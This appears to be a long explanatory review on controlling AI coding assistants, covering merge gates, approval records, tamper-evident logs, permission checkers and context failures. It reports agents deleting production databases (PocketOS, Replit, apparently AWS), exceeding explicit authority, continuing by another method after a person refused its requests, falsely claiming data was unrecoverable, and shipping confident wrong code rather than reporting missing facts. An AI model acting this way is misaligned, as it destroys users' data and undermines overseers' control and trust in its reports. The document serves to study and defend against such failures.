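| Approval | Tomas, `a41f`, 10:05 | Tomas, `b318`, 13:10 | Ines, `e77b`, 16:02 |
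| Required check on the last commit | 10:01 to 10:04, success | 13:20 to 13:24, success | 16:03 to 16:09, success |
| Merged | 10:12 | 13:30 | 16:05 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The reminder email change fails because Ines added a commit after Tomas had approved it, so nobody approved the code that was merged. The invoice page change fails because its check was still running at the time of the merge. The check succeeded four minutes later, but that doesn't show that the team had the evidence when it merged.

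If a check ran several times, the test uses the latest run that started before the merge, so a later failure overrides an earlier success. The test accepts only successful checks, whereas GitHub's gate also accepts skipped ones.

A correctly configured gate should already guarantee both conditions on a protected branch. The test is still useful because it finds merges made while the gate was off, or on branches it never covered. Manji needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to check all 786 pull requests, so a team could run the test on a schedule.

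The test compares accounts, so it can't detect an assistant that uses a person's account. All 71 merges at Bashi AI that relied on an assistant's submission passed the test. The shop's payment terms would also pass if an assistant had clicked "approve" while logged in as Tomas.

### Recording who decided

Giving each assistant its own account is only a partial remedy on GitHub, because the permission to open pull requests also lets an account review them. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring an owner's approval, so that assistants can still comment but their approvals don't count. He also recommends letting only people change the gate's settings. Bashi AI had not yet tried any of this when he wrote the paper.

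Separate accounts identify who submitted an approval, but a person may still have told the assistant to submit it. So the record also needs a field for the person who decided. That field is useful only if the person fills it in through a channel the assistant can't use, such as an account with its own login, because otherwise the name could be just the assistant's claim.

The field also has to represent the decision accurately. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests on the condition, written in the approval text, that the team fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The engineer could have prevented this by requesting changes instead, which would have held up the merges.

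An approval should also be tied to what the person examined. GitHub stores the commit that each approval refers to. At Bashi AI, GitHub discarded 106 approvals in less than three weeks because of later commits, which affected a quarter of the pull requests.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the approval to more than the code. It defines a "commit" as any action that can't easily be undone, such as merging code or publishing an article. A small program called the adapter holds the only credential that can carry out the action. Before it acts, the adapter confirms that the work went through the required approval step, that the approved content hasn't changed and that the approval was given under the current transaction's version of the rules. It also confirms that any reused or automated approval was valid.

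The adapter offers no protection if the assistant can access the credential some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. The researchers have tested parts of the design on synthetic plans and public records, but not in a working approval system.

### The review bundle and the log

Auditors and reviewers need the approval together with the material that supported it. A review bundle collects the change, its check results, a plan for reversing it and other evidence. For the payment terms, it might contain:

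```yaml
change:      pull request 318, revision a41f
written_by:  assistant, at Ines's request
checks:      required check passed on a41f at 10:04
rollback:    revert the merge, then restore the saved due dates
evidence:
  - section 4 of the wholesale contract
  - due date of a late delivery, worked out by hand
  - output from a trial restore of the saved dates
decided_by:  Tomas, 10:05, from an account no assistant can use
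policy:      approval rules, version 12
```

The trial restore is there to test whether the rollback plan works, because the shop's earlier plan relied on a backup that no step created.

A program can check that a bundle of evidence is complete. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that requires particular types of evidence for each action, such as a current change approval and a rollback plan for a deployment. Other documents can't replace a missing approval, no matter how many there are. If any required evidence is missing, the system sends the action to a person instead of allowing it.

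The system did not wrongly allow any of 60,000 synthetic cases, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers generated both the cases and the correct answers. On 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulations, two people agreed on every decision, and a language model came closer to their answers than the fixed rules did. The fixed rules were more cautious, so they would presumably send people some requests that didn't need human review.

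*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the CI service, the review platform and the security scanner each sign their own results. The assistant can collect the signed results but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the signing keys. Each result also contains an identifier for one requested action and an expiry time, so the assistant can't use last week's test results for today's deployment. A fixed program then applies the policy. In one example, a deployment needs passing tests with at least 80% coverage, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities.

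A signature shows which service made a statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. If the scanner misses a vulnerability, its signed report will be wrong.

Researchers propose bundles like this much more often than they test them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 sources on AI agents that run networks and cloud services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. They recommend that each increase in an agent's authority come with its own evidence requirements, independent gates and rollback duties.

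A team also needs to know that nobody has altered the records since. A tamper-evident log makes each entry depend on the one before it. For entry number *i* with contents Rᵢ, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues calculate:

```text
hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)
```

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the bars mean that the program joins the previous hash to the new entry. If someone changes the approver's name in entry 40, the hashes of entry 40 and all later entries change.

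Anyone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and avoid detection by recalculating every hash after it. To prevent this, the team can keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the assistant can't write, or have a separate service sign it. The log also preserves entries that were false when written. At Bashi AI, a tamper-evident log would have kept the merge script's four false passes unchanged.

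### Reusing an earlier approval

If every new commit cancels an approval, people have to approve some changes repeatedly. At Bashi AI, 29 of the 106 cancelled approvals were lost only because someone had merged the latest code from main into the branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort, which suggests that the second approval added little.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether a system could reuse the earlier decision instead. Their method reuses a decision on a pull request only if the repository, the version of the rules, the check results and the diff are all the same, ignoring formatting differences in the diff that don't matter. The earlier reviewer must also still have the authority to approve. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision.

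They replayed three public collections of past human decisions in order and compared the results reuse would have produced with what people actually decided. They also tried adding rules that let some cases skip review, such as pull requests that changed only documentation. The last column gives the share of skipped reviews in which the result differed from the person's decision. The figures for reuse alone on pull requests and translations follow from the published totals.

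| Human decisions | Method | Reviews skipped | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 on assistants' pull requests | Reuse | 0.9% | About 4% |
| | Reuse and a documentation rule | 8.5% | About 1% |
| 236,532 on machine translations | Reuse | 16.8% | About 32% |
| | Reuse and a rule for low-risk text | 25.0% | About 42% |
| 1,447 on writing suggestions | Reuse | 72.0% | About 38% |

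Reusing earlier decisions would have saved very little work on pull requests, because the same diff rarely came up twice with the same check results. Reuse was possible more often for translations and writing suggestions, but people often made a different decision even when the recorded context matched. The record may have left out something that mattered to them, or they may have been inconsistent.

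The rule for translations did worst. It let short passages on low-risk subjects skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure, but its decision differed from the human one in roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through. In some of those cases, a person had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, which the checks didn't cover.

Neither agreement nor disagreement shows whether a decision was right. The studies of public repositories found that many pull requests merge without any visible review, so reuse may only repeat a decision that nobody considered carefully. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the experiment couldn't test that condition on real cases.

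An unchanged diff can also have new effects if the code around it has changed. Suppose Tomas approves a change that calls `payment_due`, and another merge then changes what that function returns. The diff stays the same, and the check results may also stay the same if no test covers the new behaviour. Reusing Tomas's approval would then apply it to a version of the program he never reviewed.

### What the approver understood

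With all these records, the shop could show that Tomas himself approved revision `a41f` after its required check had passed. It still couldn't show that he understood the change, because a system can save exactly what it displayed to a reviewer but not what the reviewer read or thought about. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise caution that, in their own design, a valid approval doesn't establish that the decision was correct.

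Written comments are also weak evidence of understanding. Before the merges of 14 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. One of the firm's two engineers reported using review agents to draft reviews, so agents may have drafted these. The two engineers rated the statement that they read and understood every changed line 3 and 4 out of 5. They gave these ratings to their own manager, so they may have rated themselves too highly.

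Manji recommends that a team state what its approvals mean and regularly ask reviewers what they read and what they leave to tools. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line. An auditor who knows this can judge how much review the approval represents.

Even a flawless record would not have corrected the shop's first version of its payment terms. A review bundle would have helped mainly by showing that the contract was missing from the list of evidence.

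## Which damage never appears in the proposed change?

A merge gate examines only what someone submits to it, so it can miss damage that the assistant's commands do along the way.

Suppose the online shop asks an assistant to correct a spelling mistake in its reminder emails. To find an invoice for a test, the assistant opens a settings file, reads the password for the live database, logs in and runs a badly written query that erases 300 due dates. It then corrects the spelling and opens a pull request with a one-line diff. Every check passes, and Tomas reads the line and approves it. The harness has probably also sent the password outside the shop's computers, because it sends the text of any file the model reads to the company that runs the model.

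Data loss was the most common real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' incident catalogue. The companies involved in three widely reported cases have published their own accounts.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and customers. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 the coding assistant Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working for the company in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

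The assistant could do this because it found a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, in this case one with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF that the token was in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

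Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own write-up, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but the page for creating them didn't make the difference obvious. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. However, these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

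The assistant deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, where deletions took effect immediately. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours and the person could undo the deletion. The API request also deleted the records of the volume's backups, so the backups appeared to be gone, and Crane at first believed that PocketOS had lost three months of reservations.

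Crane confirmed the following Monday that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters such as a data centre fire, whether or not a customer sets up backups, but Abdelwahab doesn't state that the recovery used them. The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to backups.

News coverage gave much attention to the assistant's "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the assistant acted, because a model asked to explain itself will write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. It does suggest that the assistant's instructions already prohibited destructive commands without approval, but that nothing enforced this rule.

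### The Cost Explorer disruption at AWS

The facts are less settled in a December 2025 case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

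Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and called the event a user error that any developer tool or manual action could have caused. It said in a statement that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that the report of a second event is entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

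The two accounts disagree about blame and the number of outages, but they can both be right about how this one happened. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, it chose a drastic repair that the role allowed. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake is also a good reason to limit the role, since permission limits apply equally to people and assistants.

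Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This adds a second person's review before a command runs, rather than before code is merged. The Stack notes that the company didn't define a "peer" or specify whether the rule covers access by an agent. These omissions matter because the records at Bashi AI showed that an approval from a second account can come from another assistant.

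AI may also have contributed to other incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents prepared for a meeting first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's assistant. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the product, but the assistant deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

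The freeze existed only as instructions to the assistant. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. A bigger gap was that the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. Any command the assistant ran as an experiment could therefore reach real records.

The assistant then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. SaaStr says that the assistant had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring databases, so its answer may have been a guess. A team that has just lost data should check the recovery options itself, because a wrong answer could lead it to lose recoverable data for good.

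Replit now gives each published app a separate production database. According to Replit's documentation, the assistant can't modify this database and can only read a copy of it. If the assistant adds or removes columns in the development database, the changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any changes that could remove data, and the user can test them on a copy of production before approving them.

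This arrangement turns a hidden command into a change that someone can review, but the user still has to review it correctly. For example, if the assistant renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the old column's data.

### Guards that act on commands

Several kinds of guard act at the tool call, where all three incidents happened, or limit the loss afterwards.

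| Guard | What it does | Deterministic? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines commands to certain folders and network addresses | Yes | Damage inside the permitted area |
| Narrow credential | Makes other systems refuse requests beyond a set scope | Yes | Damage within the scope, or a broader credential nearby |
| Separate test and production systems | Keeps experiments away from live data | Yes | Commands that use a production password |
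| Command rule | Blocks commands that match a pattern | Yes | The same action written another way |
| Approval prompt | Asks a person or a model before an action | Only the rule for when to ask | Requests that the approver misjudges |
| Delay on deletion | Keeps deleted data for a fixed time | Yes | Overwritten data and exposed secrets |
| Independent backup | Keeps a copy where the assistant can't delete it | Yes, if a program makes it on schedule | Data added since the last copy, and exposed secrets |

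Command rules are easy to add, but they depend on someone foreseeing what a dangerous command will look like. The PocketOS deletion was a web request sent with curl, a program developers constantly use for harmless requests. A rule against `rm -rf` would not have matched it. A rule against `volumeDelete` would have, but only someone who already knew about that operation could have written it.

A sandbox with no network connection would have stopped the request whatever form it took. It would also stop the assistant from downloading libraries or testing against an outside service. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because a team must configure each new capability. If PocketOS had put Railway on the list of permitted addresses so that the assistant could work on staging, the deletion would still have gone through.

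Limiting the credential is therefore the stronger control in such cases, because the system that receives the request enforces the limit. But a limited token helps little if the assistant can also find a token for the whole account in a nearby file. Railway's newer connection for AI tools avoids leaving tokens on disk. The user logs in through a browser and selects the projects that the tool may access, and the tokens expire after a short time.

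Delays and backups don't depend on recognizing a harmful command, so they work even when every earlier guard has failed. But they have to be out of reach of whatever caused the damage. The `invoices_backup` table in the shop's plan would be in the live database, so the shop could use it to reverse a faulty script's changes but would lose it if an assistant deleted the database.

No delay or backup can make an exposed secret private again. The shop would have to cancel the password, issue a new one and look for signs that anyone had used the old one.

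### Whether people read approval prompts

Many teams rely on approval prompts, where the harness pauses and asks the developer before it runs a command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tested, in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, whether people who review code carefully also read these requests carefully.

Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the 97 others who answered, 65 (67%) did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

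Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without looking closely. But 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and see more prompts.

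In the survey, developers who gave their assistants more autonomy also approved more without close review, but they didn't report using more safeguards. A sandbox that makes the action harmless could justify quick approval, but the survey gives little support for this explanation. The answers rely on people's memory of their habits, and the sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because they excluded people who finished too quickly.

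For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

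In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible in general, but the damage at PocketOS began when the assistant read a file. Although 61.7% of respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, a prompt to read a settings file may not show that the file contains a token.

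An assistant can also continue a task after a person refuses its requests. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. The action that runs can also differ from the one the person thought they had approved.

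They also recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone. At Railway, that depended on whether the request came through the dashboard or the API, and a developer could hardly have known this from the command alone.

This damage leaves no trace in the repository, so a record of the assistant's commands is often the only way to find out later what happened. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, while 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted tools to provide persistent logs.

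### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people miss. Because people approve requests so readily, several companies now use a second model to approve or reject them instead. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans.

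Anthropic also compared people with the automatic checker on 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked 143 (13.6%) and the checker blocked 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and testers may take less care than someone whose own database is at risk. Still, the decline fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they give more thought to one plan than to a long series of prompts.

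The checker does much worse when an action looks ordinary but goes beyond what the user wanted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The assistants worked on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the requests deliberately left some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask the assistant to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

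The benchmark's answer key classed 143 of the assistants' proposed actions as out of scope. The checkers approved 54% of these actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions, so their verdicts hardly distinguished authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

Switching to a stronger model from the same company didn't solve the problem. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's checker missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage of the check. The software treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked many legitimate actions.

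Yang and colleagues found a simpler explanation. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor the output of any earlier command contained the rule that made the action out of scope, so a checker could only have guessed it. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the scope, for instance that the assistant could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain user and project. They reran the checkers on the same recorded actions, with and without this sentence.

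| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from those in the first test because the checkers don't always give the same verdict when run again. Claude Code's percentages are also rough, since its assistant proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions.

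Some of the remaining errors came from missing information about the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read that output. In a separate test that used the same procedure for every model, showing the checker this output reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated explicitly, but made no improvement when it wasn't. Similarly, the PocketOS command identified the volume by a code that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production.

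Other errors came from how Codex's checker weighed its findings. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. An ordinary program could prevent this by blocking every action the checker rates as poorly authorised, whatever its risk.

Stating the scope helped even more before the checker was involved. When the assistants repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it left tasks unfinished after its attempts to write to a memory file failed.

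These results are a best case because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, which ensured that they were complete and correct. A developer who writes one may forget a limit, as the users in the original tasks did. The experiment also didn't include attackers who try to deceive the checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise warns that the company's checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the checker has too little information about the environment. It recommends running auto mode in isolated environments.

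A team that has written down an exact scope may not need a model to enforce all of it. If the assistant is allowed to delete only one user's files in the development environment, the team can give it an account with permission to delete only those files. The storage system will then block any other deletion the assistant attempts, even if it has been approved.

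## What if the assistant's context is incomplete or misread?

A precise scope can stop an assistant from deleting another user's files, but the assistant also needs facts about the project to know which of the permitted files still matter. If those facts are missing or mistaken, the resulting change can pass every guard.

### A setting that looks unused

The online shop keeps its billing settings in one file, and a developer asks the assistant to remove those that nothing uses. The assistant searches the repository for the full name of each setting. It deletes the two that appear only in the settings file:

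```diff
 config/billing.yaml
-logo_2019: img/old_logo.png
 grace_days_retail: 3
-grace_days_wholesale: 10
```

The old logo really is unused. The other deleted setting gives wholesale customers ten days after the due date before the shop charges a late fee. Its full name appears nowhere in the code because a function assembles it from two parts at run time:

```python
def grace_days(customer):
    return settings.get("grace_days_" + customer.kind, 0)
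```

With the setting gone, the function returns 0 for wholesale customers. No error appears, and the shop starts charging them a day after the due date.

| Guard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validation | Pass | The file exists, and the plan's only step has a test command that runs |
| Declared scope | Pass | The assistant changed only the file named in the plan |
| Lint and types | Pass | The settings file is still valid, and no code changed |
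| Tests | Pass | The only test of grace periods uses a retail customer |
| Description | Sounds right | "Removes two settings that no code uses" fits the diff |
| Review | Approved | The diff shows two deleted lines but not the function that reads one of them |
| Merge gate | Pass | The required check succeeded, and another account approved the last commit |

These verdicts all depend on one belief, that a setting is unused if its full name appears nowhere else. The assistant relied on it in the plan, the edit and the description, and the reviewer took it from the description, so the verdicts are not separate pieces of evidence. A mistake repeated in this way is a shared misreading. If the assistant had added a test, it might have checked only that the program still starts without the two settings. The program does start, so that test would have passed despite the mistake.

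A small addition would have exposed the mistake. A search for `grace_days_` would have found the function. A test in which a wholesale customer pays five days late would have failed, because the shop would have charged a fee. CI could also look up every setting that the function can ask for:

```python
for kind in ["retail", "wholesale"]:
    settings["grace_days_" + kind]    # stops with an error if missing
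```

But somebody has to know, or at least suspect, that the program builds names this way before they can write such a check.

### Five context failures

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on the systems around coding models, divides retrieval failures by stage. The information may be unavailable, or the system may fail to retrieve it, place it in the context, supply enough of it or use it. For choosing a guard, it also matters whether the information was still true. The same deletion could result from any of five failures:

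| Failure | How it leads to the deletion | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded nowhere | No code reads the setting, but the accountant looks it up by hand every month | A question to the people who handle billing |
| Not found | The function builds the name from two parts, so the search misses it | A search for part of the name, or the CI check above |
| Out of date | A guide says the shop has abolished the wholesale grace period, but the shop has since restored it | A warning that the code has changed since anyone checked the guide |
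| Misunderstood | The assistant reads the function and takes the fallback of 0 for the normal value | A test with a late wholesale payment |
| Lost | The developer said at the start to leave wholesale settings alone, but the harness later dropped that message to save space | A check in CI that blocks edits to those settings |

The diff is identical in all five cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it which failure occurred, but the remedies differ. Better search can't find what the accountant never wrote down, and an assistant can still misunderstand a complete set of documents. Sometimes the assistant doesn't look, as in the SWE-CC benchmark, where assistants seldom opened the documentation that contained the project's rules.

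An assistant that lacks a fact often guesses, as the one at PocketOS did when it found a credential that didn't match. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing facts using tasks with eight parts, each of which depended on a value stored in its own file. They ran four tests on each part. The median number of tests passed fell from 32 with nothing removed to 24, 16, 8 and 0 as they removed two, four, six and eight values. The median therefore fell by four for each missing value, which matches the four tests on the part that depended on it.

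When all eight values were missing, the best response was to report the problem. Claude Code did so in all eight runs with an Opus model and in six of eight with Fable, but in only two with Sonnet and one with Haiku. Codex CLI with GPT-5 (eight runs) and another harness, opencode, with GLM-5.2 (six runs) never reported it and produced confident but wrong code instead. The samples are too small for exact rates, but they show that a team can't assume an assistant has all the facts just because it doesn't report a problem.

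### What went wrong in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched the conversations for moments when a developer corrected the assistant or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded claims that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

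GPT-5.4 also labelled the causes, sometimes giving one episode several.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The assistant didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| The request was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| The assistant acted before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
| The assistant went beyond the request | 9.47% |
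| The assistant lost earlier context | 4.30% |
| A default habit overrode an explicit constraint | 2.44% |

Three of these causes roughly match context failures: incomplete requests, acting too early and lost context. Together they were assigned to at most 31% of the episodes. The true share could be higher, because more than a quarter of the episodes have no known cause and the list has no category for outdated documents. The labels are also uncertain, since the causes GPT-5.4 assigned matched those of human experts 72% of the time on a sample of 100 episodes.

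Acting too early was the most common reason assistants misdiagnosed technical problems, for instance by blaming the cache for a build failure in one file. Incomplete requests were likewise a leading reason they misread what developers wanted. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the assistant built a page that scrolls endlessly.

Most episodes did little damage. In 90.50%, the developer lost only effort or trust, and another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these 11, an assistant exceeded its explicit authority, for example by rewriting the project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

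These figures are less reassuring than they look because they cover only failures that the developer noticed and mentioned in the conversation. The deleted setting would be missing from the data, because the developer accepted the change and the session ended before the shop charged its first wrong fee. The study therefore can't show how often a misreading passes every guard.

It does suggest that assistants rarely discover their own mistakes. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the assistant corrected itself in 2.99% and needed the developer to object in 91.49%. Failures also tended to recur. The chance of a failure in a repository's next session was 51.9% after a session with at least one failure, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Either a fact that nobody has written down or a difficult project would produce this pattern.

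### Whether instruction files supply the missing facts

Two controlled experiments found no measurable gain in the number of tasks assistants solved when given instruction files, an obvious way to supply the facts.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of assistant and model on 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Model-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%, but all three differences could be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds made the assistants take more steps and raised costs, by 20% to 23% for the generated files and by up to 19% for the developers'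 files.

The assistants paid attention to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. Many files also described the project's layout, but this didn't help the assistants reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with Codex on 17 tasks and Claude Code on 15 of the same tasks. The tasks came from three Python projects. Each assistant attempted each task three times with no file, three times with the whole file in its prompt and three times with a set of reference pages that it could open when needed. The 288 valid runs gave these success rates:

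| | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true gain of 30 percentage points, so it can't rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a reliable test for a 10-point gain would need about 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined four attempts that almost succeeded and found that none failed because the assistant lacked a fact that the file could have supplied. In one, the assistant's code needed to renew a login token before it expired, but instead it waited for a request to fail and then tried again. One project's file did seem to save time. The file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and with it Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, though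 this result comes from only a handful of tasks.

Neither experiment tested a situation like the deleted setting. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of the new tasks to be detailed and precise, which removed many of the gaps an instruction file might fill. The files in both experiments gave general guidance, not the one fact a task depended on. Both experiments also used only Python projects and judged the results by tests, which don't check whether the assistant followed a convention. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the assistant couldn't work out itself.

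Mohammadi and colleagues' results suggest that it would. They invented four programming libraries, so that no model could know them from training, and asked models to update code from one version to the next. Without the documentation or the code, none of the 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the exact rules and code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. A general description of the shop's repository would probably have made little difference, but one line explaining how the program builds setting names might have prevented the deletion.

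### When the written fact is out of date

A team that writes a fact down also has to keep it current. In the 320-run study by Xu and Wu, assistants followed a stale file over the code in 90.1% of choices unless a corrective sentence gave the code priority. The study covered 16 kinds of convention and tested each in both directions. In some projects the file asked for print statements while the code used logging, and in others the reverse, so the models' own preferences can't explain the result. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices for only two kinds of convention, how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration.

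The projects' tests rarely revealed that an assistant had followed the stale file. All 80 of Claude Code's runs without the corrective sentence passed, although 86.4% of its choices followed that file. The only failures came from runs in which Codex CLI had rewritten existing code.

Claude Code usually mentioned the conflict in its final reply, which at least gave the developer a chance to act. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an assistant acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning and then acts without resolving it. A person or program can search the trajectory for such statements, but the search would miss the deleted setting because the assistant saw no conflict.

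Mohammadi and colleagues compared a stale document with no document. Assistants chose the better coding practice in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, and in 33% when they had only the code to follow. When the standard required a worse practice than the code already used, they never chose the better practice. Deleting a wrong convention is therefore better than leaving it in place, and correcting it is better still.

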